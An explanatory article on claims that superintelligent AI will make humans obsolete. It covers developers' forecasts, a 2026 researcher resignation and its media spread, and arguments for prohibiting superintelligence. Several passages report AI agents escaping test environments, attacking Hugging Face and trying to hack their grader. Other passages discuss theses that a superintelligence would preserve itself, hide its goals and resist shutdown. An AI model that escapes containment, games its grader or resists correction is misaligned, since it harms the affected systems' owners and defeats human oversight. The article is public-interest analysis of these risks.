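# Public and Political Responses to Claims That Superintelligent AI Will Make Humans Obsolete

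## What the claims say and who makes them

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, from scientific research to political persuasion. Some companies openly intend to build it. In June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said, "Before anything else, we are a superintelligence research company," according to a list of quotations kept by the campaign group ControlAI. Over the past decade, and more insistently since 2023, people who build or finance AI have told the public that such machines may do nearly all human work, run society in people's place, or end the human species. Headlines tend to summarize these predictions by saying that humans will become obsolete.

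Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. By contrast, a chess program or a system that reads X-rays may beat every human at one task and fail at all others. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has proposed an "Einstein Test" for AGI, which Kanchwala (2026) describes in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. To pass, a system that had learned only what physicists knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) complain in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* that the literature uses AGI and superintelligence interchangeably. The difference matters because a machine as good as a competent accountant threatens accountants' wages but may not be able to outmaneuver a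 government.

AGI might lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems and each generation speeds up the next. A simple calculation shows why people disagree about it so sharply. Suppose one system needs a year to design a better successor, and every later generation needs half the time of the one before. The total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, never exceeds two years. If good ideas instead get harder to find, and each generation takes 50% longer than the last, the first five generations take about thirteen years and progress keeps slowing. In practice, limits on chip production, electricity and the speed of experiments would interrupt the acceleration in the first case at some point, though perhaps only after AI had far surpassed people.

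Insiders disagree about how far this process has come. In May 2026 Hassabis spoke of "soft self-improvement", in which coding agents (AI programs that carry out programming tasks on their own) make engineers more productive; Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) adds that the systems were not yet improving unaided. A few weeks later Masayoshi Son, whose Japanese investment company SoftBank is a major backer of OpenAI, went much further. Asianet Newsable's *Masayoshi Son Believes Superintelligence May Arrive Sooner* (2026) reports that Son told CNBC AI would build OpenAI's next model because human engineers would no longer be smart enough.

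### Three meanings of "obsolete"

People who say that AI will make humans obsolete may mean any of three things. The first is economic obsolescence, where most people's work has no market value because AI does it better or more cheaply. The second is loss of authority, where AI systems instead of people make the decisions that shape society, whether or not people agreed to it. The third is human extinction.

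People could lose their jobs to AI and keep their political authority, or the reverse. If machines did all the paid work, citizens could live on dividends and public payments and still elect a parliament that could tax the machines' owners, forbid a use of AI or order a system shut down. Alternatively, nurses, builders and cooks could still work for wages while AI systems set the budget, commanded the army and decided court cases, and nobody could overrule them any longer. Extinction would end both work and government, but it could happen without people first losing either to AI. For example, a terrorist group that used a capable AI to design a sufficiently deadly pathogen could release it in a year of full employment and regular elections.

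One state may still help bring about another. People whose labor nobody needs can no longer strike, for example, and their votes may become easier to ignore. But that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence. The problem of authority also remains even if the machine is benevolent. *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2024), a philosophical paper, makes this point in its title and opens with a quip by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about our future with computers: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

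### From Good's paper to the Statement on AI Risk

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many who repeat the line leave out this condition, though The Star's *Elon Musk says ‘singularity’ is here* quotes it.

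Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought the idea to a much wider readership in 2014 with the book *Superintelligence*. It defines superintelligence as an intellect far better than human minds in "virtually all domains of interest", and presents two theses about the goals of such an intellect. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine need not be wise or kind. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources. Together the theses explain how a machine could kill people without hating them, either to avoid being switched off or to take the resources they use.

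On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American research and advocacy nonprofit, published the Statement on AI Risk. In one sentence, its signatories declared that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI researcher David Krueger had suggested a single sentence, hoping that more people would agree to it than to a long letter. Hundreds did, including more than a hundred professors of AI, the two most-cited computer scientists (Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Getting such broad agreement meant keeping the statement vague. It specifies no cause, date or remedy, and it covers only extinction, so people who feared for jobs or self-government but thought extinction far-fetched had no reason to sign it.

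### What developers and investors have said

A remark about superintelligence can be a forecast (the speaker expects the outcome), a hope (the speaker wants it) or a warning (the speaker wants others to prevent it). Some speakers express all three in one interview.

The prominent statements about work mostly forecast automation and express hope about its results. Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, predicted in July 2026 that AI and robots would handle most jobs and make human work "optional", and suggested that governments might provide a "universal high income". The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* notes that this optimism suits Musk's interests because Tesla makes humanoid robots. Mechanize, an AI company, made a blunter forecast in October 2025: "Full automation will likely bring wages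 below subsistence level." It still expects most people to be far better off because they could live on investments and pensions, though this would only help people who have them.

Musk's remarks on who will be in charge belong under loss of authority, and their tone has changed considerably. In 2015 he warned the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson that superintelligent robots would use humans as pets. Fortune (2015) paired this with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's hope that very clever machines would know they "have to keep nature, and humans are part of nature". A year later, at the Code Conference in California, Musk said that even if things went well, "we would be a pet basically. Like a house cat" (The Journal, *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us to the role of a 'house cat'*). By July 2025 he was predicting that the idea of humans managing an economy would come to seem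 quaint, according to *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025).

Musk gave the fullest version of the argument in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He expected AI to exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, and the human share of all intelligence to fall below one percent sometime later. Musk said that if there were a million times more machine intelligence than biological intelligence, people would be "foolish to assume" that they could stay in charge. He said they could try to give AI good values, above all curiosity, so that it finds humanity too interesting to destroy. Patel objected that humans are curious too, but have not expanded the territory of chimpanzees. Musk replied that humans have made protected zones for them, and conceded that his plan offered "only probabilities".

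Musk returned to the chimpanzee comparison in July 2026, when Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of The Economist, asked about human control ten years from now. He thought it unlikely that humans would still be in control. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he also says that people should probably leave a "stop button" alone even if one existed, since abundance is the most likely result. He had first used the comparison as a warning, but now he was making a forecast and hoping it would turn out well. *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, reports that in an interview aired that October, Musk added that a superintelligence might have little interest in ruling people, much as people seldom interfere with chimpanzees in the forest. The comparison supports part of the argument, since a wide gap in intelligence can leave the weaker side with no say. But it is a poor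 guide to what the stronger side will want, because people design AI, however imperfectly, while chimpanzees did not design humans.

Son describes a similar future more hopefully. In June 2024, Son claimed to have been put on Earth to create a superintelligence 10,000 times smarter than a human (Daniel, 2024, *SoftBank’s billionaire CEO says he was put on Earth*). RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish* reports that on December 5, 2025, Son told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, that beside such machines "we become fish". Son said the machines would treat people as people treat their pets: "We try to make them happy." Lee laughed and admitted to being "a bit concerned now". Son's reassurance that the machines have no need to eat us addresses the fear of extinction but not the loss of authority, because people kept like pets would not make the decisions.

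AI developers' statements about extinction are usually warnings, and some predate their companies. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When an interviewer asked in October 2025 whether he still thought so, Altman said "Yes." Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, guessed in 2011 that the chance of human extinction within a year of something like human-level AI was "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke in September 2025 of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction. These quotations all come from ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence and selects quotations that support its case, so they fairly record what these people have said when worried but don't represent everything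 they have said.

Estimates of the risk also become firmer when others repeat them. Musk told Senator Ted Cruz in March 2025 that killer robots annihilating humanity was "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. NDTV's *Elon Musk Believes Humans Will Lose Control In A Decade* reported in July 2026 that Musk stood by a figure of 10 to 20%. In the transcript, the interviewer brings up the figure. Musk answers that the risk is "not zero" and, when she presses him, talks about the heat death of the universe.

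Some statements do not fit under a single heading. Richard Sutton, a winner of computing's highest honor, the Turing Award, urged people in September 2023 to "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He was making a forecast, but "succession" could mean that AI governs living people or that it replaces them.

### When they expect it

Predicted dates are hard to compare because the speakers are predicting different things. In October 2023, Son predicted AGI in less than ten years, but he meant AI smarter than people, which is closer to superintelligence (Fortune, *Softbank’s CEO says you’ll end up like a mindless goldfish*, 2023).

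| Speaker and date | What would arrive | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son, October 2023 | AI that outperforms humans at a broad range of tasks | Before late 2033 | Fortune |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | Possibly within "a few thousand days" (3,000 days end in late 2032) | El Louadi and Ben Romdhane |
| Legg, January 2025 | AGI | 50% chance within three years | ControlAI |
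| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2026, or 2027 at the latest | The Star |
| Hassabis, May 2026 | AGI | Around 2030, possibly 2029 | Axios |
| Musk, July 2026 | AI that exceeds all human intelligence combined | About 2031 | *Elon Musk on AI* |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI | Within two to three years | Kanchwala |

Hassabis's latest forecast for artificial general intelligence, two to three years, is a smaller revision than the news coverage made it sound. In June 2026 he had said three to five years, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), a Chinese news report that traces his successive estimates. The early end of the range moved from mid-2029 to late 2028, and the late end from mid-2031 to late 2029, counting from the month of each remark. Part of the apparent speed-up is the time that passed between the two remarks. Hassabis also meant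 the forecast as a warning. After telling an audience in May that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity" (the singularity being the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence), he told Axios that the wording was deliberately "a little bit provocative", to get governments and economists to prepare.

Such forecasts had less evidence behind them in 2023. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts had found that the median AI researcher thought machines would not have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than workers until 2061, and skeptics of the Statement on AI Risk could point to the missed promises of self-driving cars. A report published on November 5, 2026 by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, made the forecasts harder to dismiss. It found that the models inside Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as in late 2025, and attributed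 most of the speedup to AI agents that help with the research. Two forecasting groups, Sentinel and the AI Futures Project, revised their predictions after reading it, and Sentinel now expects superhuman AI around 2028. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and investor, objected that METR's conclusions were "too hard to verify". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the company's heavy redactions made checking harder, but argued that the missing details could help others go faster. The finding bears most directly on the dates in the table, and provides little evidence about whether people would then lose their work, their authority or their lives.

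## How the warnings of September 2026 reached the public and Washington

Before September 2026, warnings about superintelligence mostly reached people who already read about AI. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher little known outside the industry, resigned from Anthropic and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. Within two days, a Pentagon official had rebutted him at a defense conference, and a Chinese financial news service had reported the rebuttal.

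### A week in September

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models for others to download. In the first days of September, OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke publicly about where the technology was heading. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) sums up their message, using the reporters' own adjectives, as AI speeding into a "scary, uncontrollable phase".

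Coxon published his first post on Tuesday, September 8, at 5:04 p.m. California time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote that neither company was behaving responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In later posts, he wrote that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives voice this fear in private but tone it down for the press. He said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes. He said that people at Anthropic had, but felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they trusted nobody else to act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble". He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought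 that preventing a global race might require "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

Evan Hubinger replied 83 minutes later, based on the times encoded in X's post IDs. Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He also said that the risk from current models is low, and TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) included that qualification.

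Before midnight in California, two more Anthropic researchers had backed Coxon. Samuel Marks, who works on supervising AI systems that may be more capable than their supervisors, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly within a few years. He added that, in general, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*).

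Axios published the story just after six on Wednesday morning, Washington time, ten hours after the first post. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise", but they wanted members of Congress to know that the people making AI thought a catastrophe was possible. That day Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, endorsed Coxon's concerns and promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had been working on the bill before Coxon resigned, but the posts brought it attention. Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg reports that a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

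By Thursday morning Paul Christiano had joined in. He once headed safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in 2016 he wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Amodei and others. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or shut down an AI system. This could lead to extinction, but the headline blurs the distinction between the two.

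Emil Michael, the Defense Department's chief technology officer, responded the same day at a conference in Washington, saying it was easy to get caught in a "doom loop" about putting 40% of Americans out of work and destroying humanity. "It just goes to fear of data centers, fear of change," he said, according to *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg report published in Claims Journal. He thought the free market, cooperation within the industry and talks with government could contain the harms.

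Coxon's posts do not mention jobs or data centers. Michael treated economic obsolescence and extinction as one issue, and mostly explained why people might be afraid without showing that they are wrong to be. He did not explain how markets and cooperation, which might reduce some risks, would keep a superintelligence under control. He leads the military's adoption of AI and had helped run failed negotiations with Anthropic, which wanted limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon had since declared the company a threat to the supply chain. This may explain some of his impatience with warnings from Anthropic's staff, although Coxon was criticizing Anthropic as well.

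Hours later, the Chinese financial news service 财联社 reported Michael's remarks in *美国防部高官公开驳斥AI“末日论”，称担忧源于对变革的恐惧* (2026), so its readers learned of the warning through an official's denial of it. The article also briefly profiled Coxon, a British mathematics graduate of Cambridge and a core contributor to OpenAI's model GPT-4o.

On Thursday evening American viewers could hear from Coxon himself in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill* (2026). He described AI as safe to use today but a possible threat to humanity later, and said its development "doesn't look that different" from the film *Terminator*. The comparison needs no explanation for television viewers, but it also suggests armed robots, which his posts never mention.

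Jacob had just quit when Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, told CNN on Sunday, September 13, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," as the software blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *I Agree With Jacob*. President Trump dismissed the fears the next day.

### Why this resignation spread

Other insiders had said much the same. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" in a post that drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 with a warning that "the world is in peril", which drew about a million views. Coxon's first post drew 169 million, almost 28 times Leike's total. Being an insider made Coxon credible but can't explain the difference, because Leike and Sharma were insiders too, and Leike was far better known in the field.

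His wording probably helped. Readers of "could kill us all by the end of the decade" learn who could die and by when, and headline writers can use the phrase unchanged. By comparison, "shiny products" is a complaint about a company's priorities, and "the world is in peril" could refer to many different dangers.

Coxon's financial sacrifice became part of the story later. He told Axios on Wednesday evening that he had quit two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, or become his to keep. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. By then the post had more than 115 million views, and his thread does not mention shares, so the sacrifice can hardly have caused the first surge. It was more useful as an answer to people who suspected a marketing stunt, though only a partial one, because he still held shares in OpenAI.

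Sources also disagree about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic. He told Axios that he had been there for four months and that shares vest after six. TechSpot reports that he moved from OpenAI in July 2026, which would make it about two months. On X, the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that he could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". By all three accounts he gave up unvested shares, but he spent most of his three years in the industry at OpenAI, which weakens him as a witness to Anthropic's conduct in particular. His comments to Mills were also much milder than "Neither company is acting responsibly". He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he worried about what pressure to race would do.

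Paddo thinks confirmation by colleagues made the decisive difference. After earlier resignations, nobody inside the companies said much. This time the head of alignment science put a number on the claim, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Their responses turned one person's accusation into something closer to an admission by the industry. The timing fits this explanation, since Hubinger replied before most of the eventual audience had seen the post. But colleagues may also have felt free to speak because the post was already spreading.

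The audience's mood had also changed. Garfinkle (2026), in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*, argues that the message was old and that people were "finally scared enough to believe it". The summer's break-ins had given readers a real example of an AI system leaving its test environment. With only one case of this size, nobody can tell how much the message spread because of the break-ins and how much because of Hubinger.

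Some of the publicity was prepared. The Wall Street Journal ran an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted, and three accounts that deal with AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. To paddo this looks like an ordinary press embargo, in which a newspaper gets a story early and agrees on a time to publish. On September 24 the technology outlet Pirate Wires, citing unnamed sources, reported that a public relations firm called DEY. was booking Coxon's interviews, although he had denied working with outside organizations. SmokingJoe (2026) copied the report to a conservative forum in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If the sources are right, Coxon misled people about how his media appearances came about, and his rise was partly organized, though *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* (Pearl, 2026) calls him an "overnight sensation".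 The firm's involvement would not explain why senior Anthropic staff agreed with him in public.

### What the audience figures count

X adds a view each time it displays a post to a logged-in user, even if the user scrolls past without reading it. A user who sees the same post twice adds two views. If the average user saw Coxon's post three times, 169 million views would have come from about 56 million people.

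News reports often treated view counts as numbers of people. The Associated Press wrote that the posts "reached more than 100 million people overnight". *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of 150 million views and, a few sentences later, Wired's statement that the posts reached more than 100 million people. A reader could easily assume both numbers measure the same thing.

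The figure of 115 million views also covers only the first post, in which Coxon resigns and accuses the companies of gambling with lives. The sentence about killing everyone by the end of the decade is in the third post, which has its own view count, but Mills quotes it as part of the first. Many people saw the sentence in screenshots, in headlines and on television, but no counter totals those views.

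*The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces Coxon's first post with 791,000 likes, 164,000 reposts and 19,900 replies. The view count was 169 million both on September 13 and in the article two days later, so the post had nearly stopped spreading. There was one like for every 214 views and one reply for every 8,500. A like can mean agreement, sympathy or a wish to find the post again, and some people reposted it to mock it. The polls taken afterwards are better evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. The same page shows that little of the audience saw an objection, since Bremmer's remark about six weeks on the job had 20,300 views, about one for every 8,300 of Coxon's.

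Some details changed as outlets repeated the story. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, roughly four years away, and Hubinger about the next ten years. VandeHei and Allen combined both into a warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade". paddo's summary also applied Hubinger's 10% to "this decade", although the article quoted him correctly. TechSpot credited Coxon with Marks's remark that senior employees worry more. Each error is small, but shortening a ten-year estimate to four years makes the danger sound much more urgent.

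Bode (2026) complains more harshly in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press spent weeks telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. Coxon made neither claim; he wrote about what future systems might be able to do, and a system does not need awareness to break into a computer network. Bode's criticism is fair when applied to coverage that confused these ideas, but it does not refute Coxon's warning.

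### The slower routes

Companies, authors and campaigners had been warning the public and politicians for years by other means. An essay lets an executive set out a position with all its conditions, but those who finish it mostly follow the industry already, and everyone else sees the line a journalist picks out. The day before the CNN interview, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slower development but says this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A viewer who heard only that Amodei largely agreed with Coxon could reasonably have concluded that he wanted the temporary ban Coxon had floated.

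Books reach fewer people but hold their attention for longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a bestseller, praised by people as different as the television host Whoopi Goldberg and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. In a post for the book's first anniversary, also titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recall that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress in January 2026. It took about four months to get that far, compared with two days at most for Coxon's thread. From their seats, Sherman's colleagues could read only the cover, which gives the book's conclusion but not the argument for it.

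In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They had more authority than Coxon, and their request was more specific than most of his thread. Yet according to Lichtenberg, none of the earlier resignations and statements drew as quick a response from both parties as Coxon did. Open letters lack the personal story of a resignation, and one with so many signatories, like the Statement on AI Risk, has to leave out claims that some of them doubt.

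Congressional testimony lets lawmakers ask a witness what a warning means, but they can also steer the witness away from it. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman answered about jobs. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry who was also testifying, pointed out that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman then spoke of "significant harm to the world", which was too general to act on.

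Investors and their lawyers may also read about the same dangers in a share prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling stock to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares when Coxon resigned. American law requires a prospectus to disclose important risks, and shareholders can sue over omissions. This gives companies a reason to be candid, but it also means lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong. A reader who finds a catastrophe listed alongside lawsuits, competitors and chip supplies therefore cannot tell whether executives are seriously worried about it or lawyers insisted on including it.

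Private briefings reach the smallest audience, but possibly the most useful one. ControlAI, the campaign group that collects developers' quotations, meets legislators individually or in small groups, mostly in Britain to begin with. Leticia García Martínez, who gave many of the British briefings, wrote in May 2025 that she had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians since late 2024. By December 2025, more than 100 had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Both figures come from ControlAI, and backing a campaign commits a legislator to much less than a vote does. The legislators also hear only one side of the case, without the objections that a hearing or a newspaper might add.

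A briefer, however, can end by asking for something the listener can do. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, complains that Coxon never told people what to do about the danger. Coxon did mention a temporary ban and urged researchers at the AI companies to speak up, but he gave no instructions to everyone else who saw the thread.

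## The case for stopping the development of superintelligence

People who take these warnings literally do have a remedy in mind. They want governments to forbid everyone to build a superintelligence, at least until someone can show that it would be safe. Two weeks after Coxon resigned, Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, told governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Miotti founded ControlAI, whose staff had been briefing legislators in private. The argument has five steps:

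1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence and may succeed within years.
2. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably safe.
3. If an unsafe one escaped control, people could not undo the mistake.
4. Competition keeps any single company from stopping.
5. Governments must therefore stop all of them together.

Amodei accepts much of this reasoning and still rejects a ban, so the dispute also divides people who agree that the danger is serious.

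### From the companies' goal to a ban

The companies have stated their aims publicly, but whether they can achieve them is an open question. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) argues that there is no reason to expect AI progress to stop near human level. In the board game Go, AI went in about a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can often give an AI ten times more computing power by connecting ten times more chips, whereas the width of the birth canal has limited the size of the human brain. Go is weak evidence about other work because a program can learn from millions of games against itself, and nobody can practice running a government that way. But even an AI that only matched the best researchers could run as thousands of copies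 working around the clock.

A modern AI model is a neural network with hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model scores well. Developers do not write its behavior line by line, and nobody understands most of what the weights do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, base the central argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on this fact. They expect training to favor systems that pursue goals, because pursuing goals raises scores on many tasks. But developers can only reward behavior that looks right, and cannot choose the goals that produce it. They think those goals are "vanishingly unlikely" to match human values. They compare this to evolution, in which natural selection favored people who had more children, but people came to want sex itself and invented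 contraception.

The break-in at Hugging Face gave this theory some support. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. The incident is good evidence that developers cannot reliably keep today's agents within their instructions. It is weaker evidence for the alien goals the book predicts, because agents that attack their grader may only be pursuing a high score, which is close to what training rewards.

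Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures. In ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), former Homeland Security official Nick Reese suggests that AI companies should measure success as airlines do, by how long they have gone without a crash. Airlines became that safe partly by investigating crashes. Proponents of a ban think this approach would fail with superintelligence, because a system with the wrong goals would have reason to hide them until nobody could switch it off. Yudkowsky and Soares compare opposing such a system to playing the chess program Stockfish, where an ordinary player cannot foresee the winning move but can be confident of losing. Unlike chess players, who start with equal pieces, people would start with all the power plants, factories and armies. A proponent can answer that companies and governments are already connecting AI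 to these kinds of systems because it is useful.

Proponents appeal to governments because of competition. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by AI company employees, now has 1,386 signatures, including Amodei's. It describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. Suppose two laboratories racing each other create a 10% chance of catastrophe. If one quits, the chance might fall to 9%, but the quitter loses its revenue and its influence over the result. If both quit, the danger from them disappears, an outcome both might prefer but neither can bring about alone.

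Some proponents think this reasoning excuses the companies too easily. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). A company that gave up its business over the danger would at least persuade governments that its warnings were sincere. The blogger Scott Alexander had argued against SURA, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had defended it in reply.

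### How readers received the book

Yudkowsky and Soares want to halt large-scale development of general AI everywhere, possibly with an exception for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Reviewers disagreed sharply about whether their book justifies such a drastic step. David Shariatmadari of The Guardian found it "as clear as its conclusions are hard to swallow" and urged anyone who cares about the future to read it. In The Atlantic, Adam Becker judged Yudkowsky and Soares sincere but "just wrong", and said they had not made a scientific case. Marcus, who had testified alongside Altman in 2023, wrote in The Times Literary Supplement that the situation was worrying, but "not nearly as worrying as the authors suggest".

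Clara Collier, writing in Asterisk, found the book less coherent than the authors' earlier writing and thought it left some premises unexplained. Her criticism is harder to attribute to hostility, because the magazine belongs to the effective altruism movement, where many people share the authors' fears. Steven Levy of Wired considered the authors' remedy even less plausible than the catastrophe, but admitted he could not be sure they were wrong.

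Most of these criticisms target the authors' confidence, but the case for stopping does not require that much confidence. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people, the figure Hubinger gave as a minimum, amounts to 800 million deaths on average. Stopping could also lead to deaths that a safe AI would have prevented. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if a superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a delay would have to last about thirteen years to result in 800 million deaths. This calculation assumes that the delay removes the danger completely; if it only halves the danger, the limit is between six and seven years. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% would accept a delay of only about seven weeks.

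### The Statement on Superintelligence

A reader has to follow a long theory to agree with the book. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* requires much less of the reader. The nonprofit, which works on large-scale risks from technology, published it on October 22, 2025. Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported the launch that day, although a copy of the press release on the institute's website is dated March 27, 2026.

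The Statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until a broad consensus of scientists holds that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore refuse the technology even if scientists declared it safe, for instance because people did not want to lose their work or their say in government. An introductory paragraph names both concerns, along with extinction, so the Statement covers all three meanings of "obsolete", unlike the 2023 Statement on AI Risk. But it does not specify how many scientists make a consensus, which country's public must agree or who would decide whether the conditions had been met.

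Those gaps probably helped to attract signatories. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Hinton and Bengio alongside the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed, as did the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, the pope's AI adviser Paolo Benanti and Prince Harry.

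Bengio and Moore can both sign a text that forbids superintelligence for now, though their comments show that they want different things. Bengio wants scientists to work out how "to safely advance toward superintelligence", so he could support lifting the prohibition one day. Moore calls creating such machines immoral and "completely unnecessary", and might never support lifting it.

The Future of Life Institute now reports 134,015 signatures on the Statement, up from more than 800 at the launch. Since anyone can sign online, governments can learn more from who signed early than from the total. The early signatories show that a politician could support a prohibition without joining one party's cause. A majority in the poll that the institute released with the Statement also wanted development to wait for scientific agreement on safety.

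### Prohibition, pause and slowdown

A prohibition forbids development until stated conditions are met, however long that takes. A pause stops it for a limited time, and a slowdown reduces its pace. Reports often confuse these terms. Nation Thailand called the Statement a "halt" in its headline and a "pause" in its text. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only requires adequate safety measures. But a rule that forbids an activity until someone proves it safe is still a ban until then, and it could be permanent.

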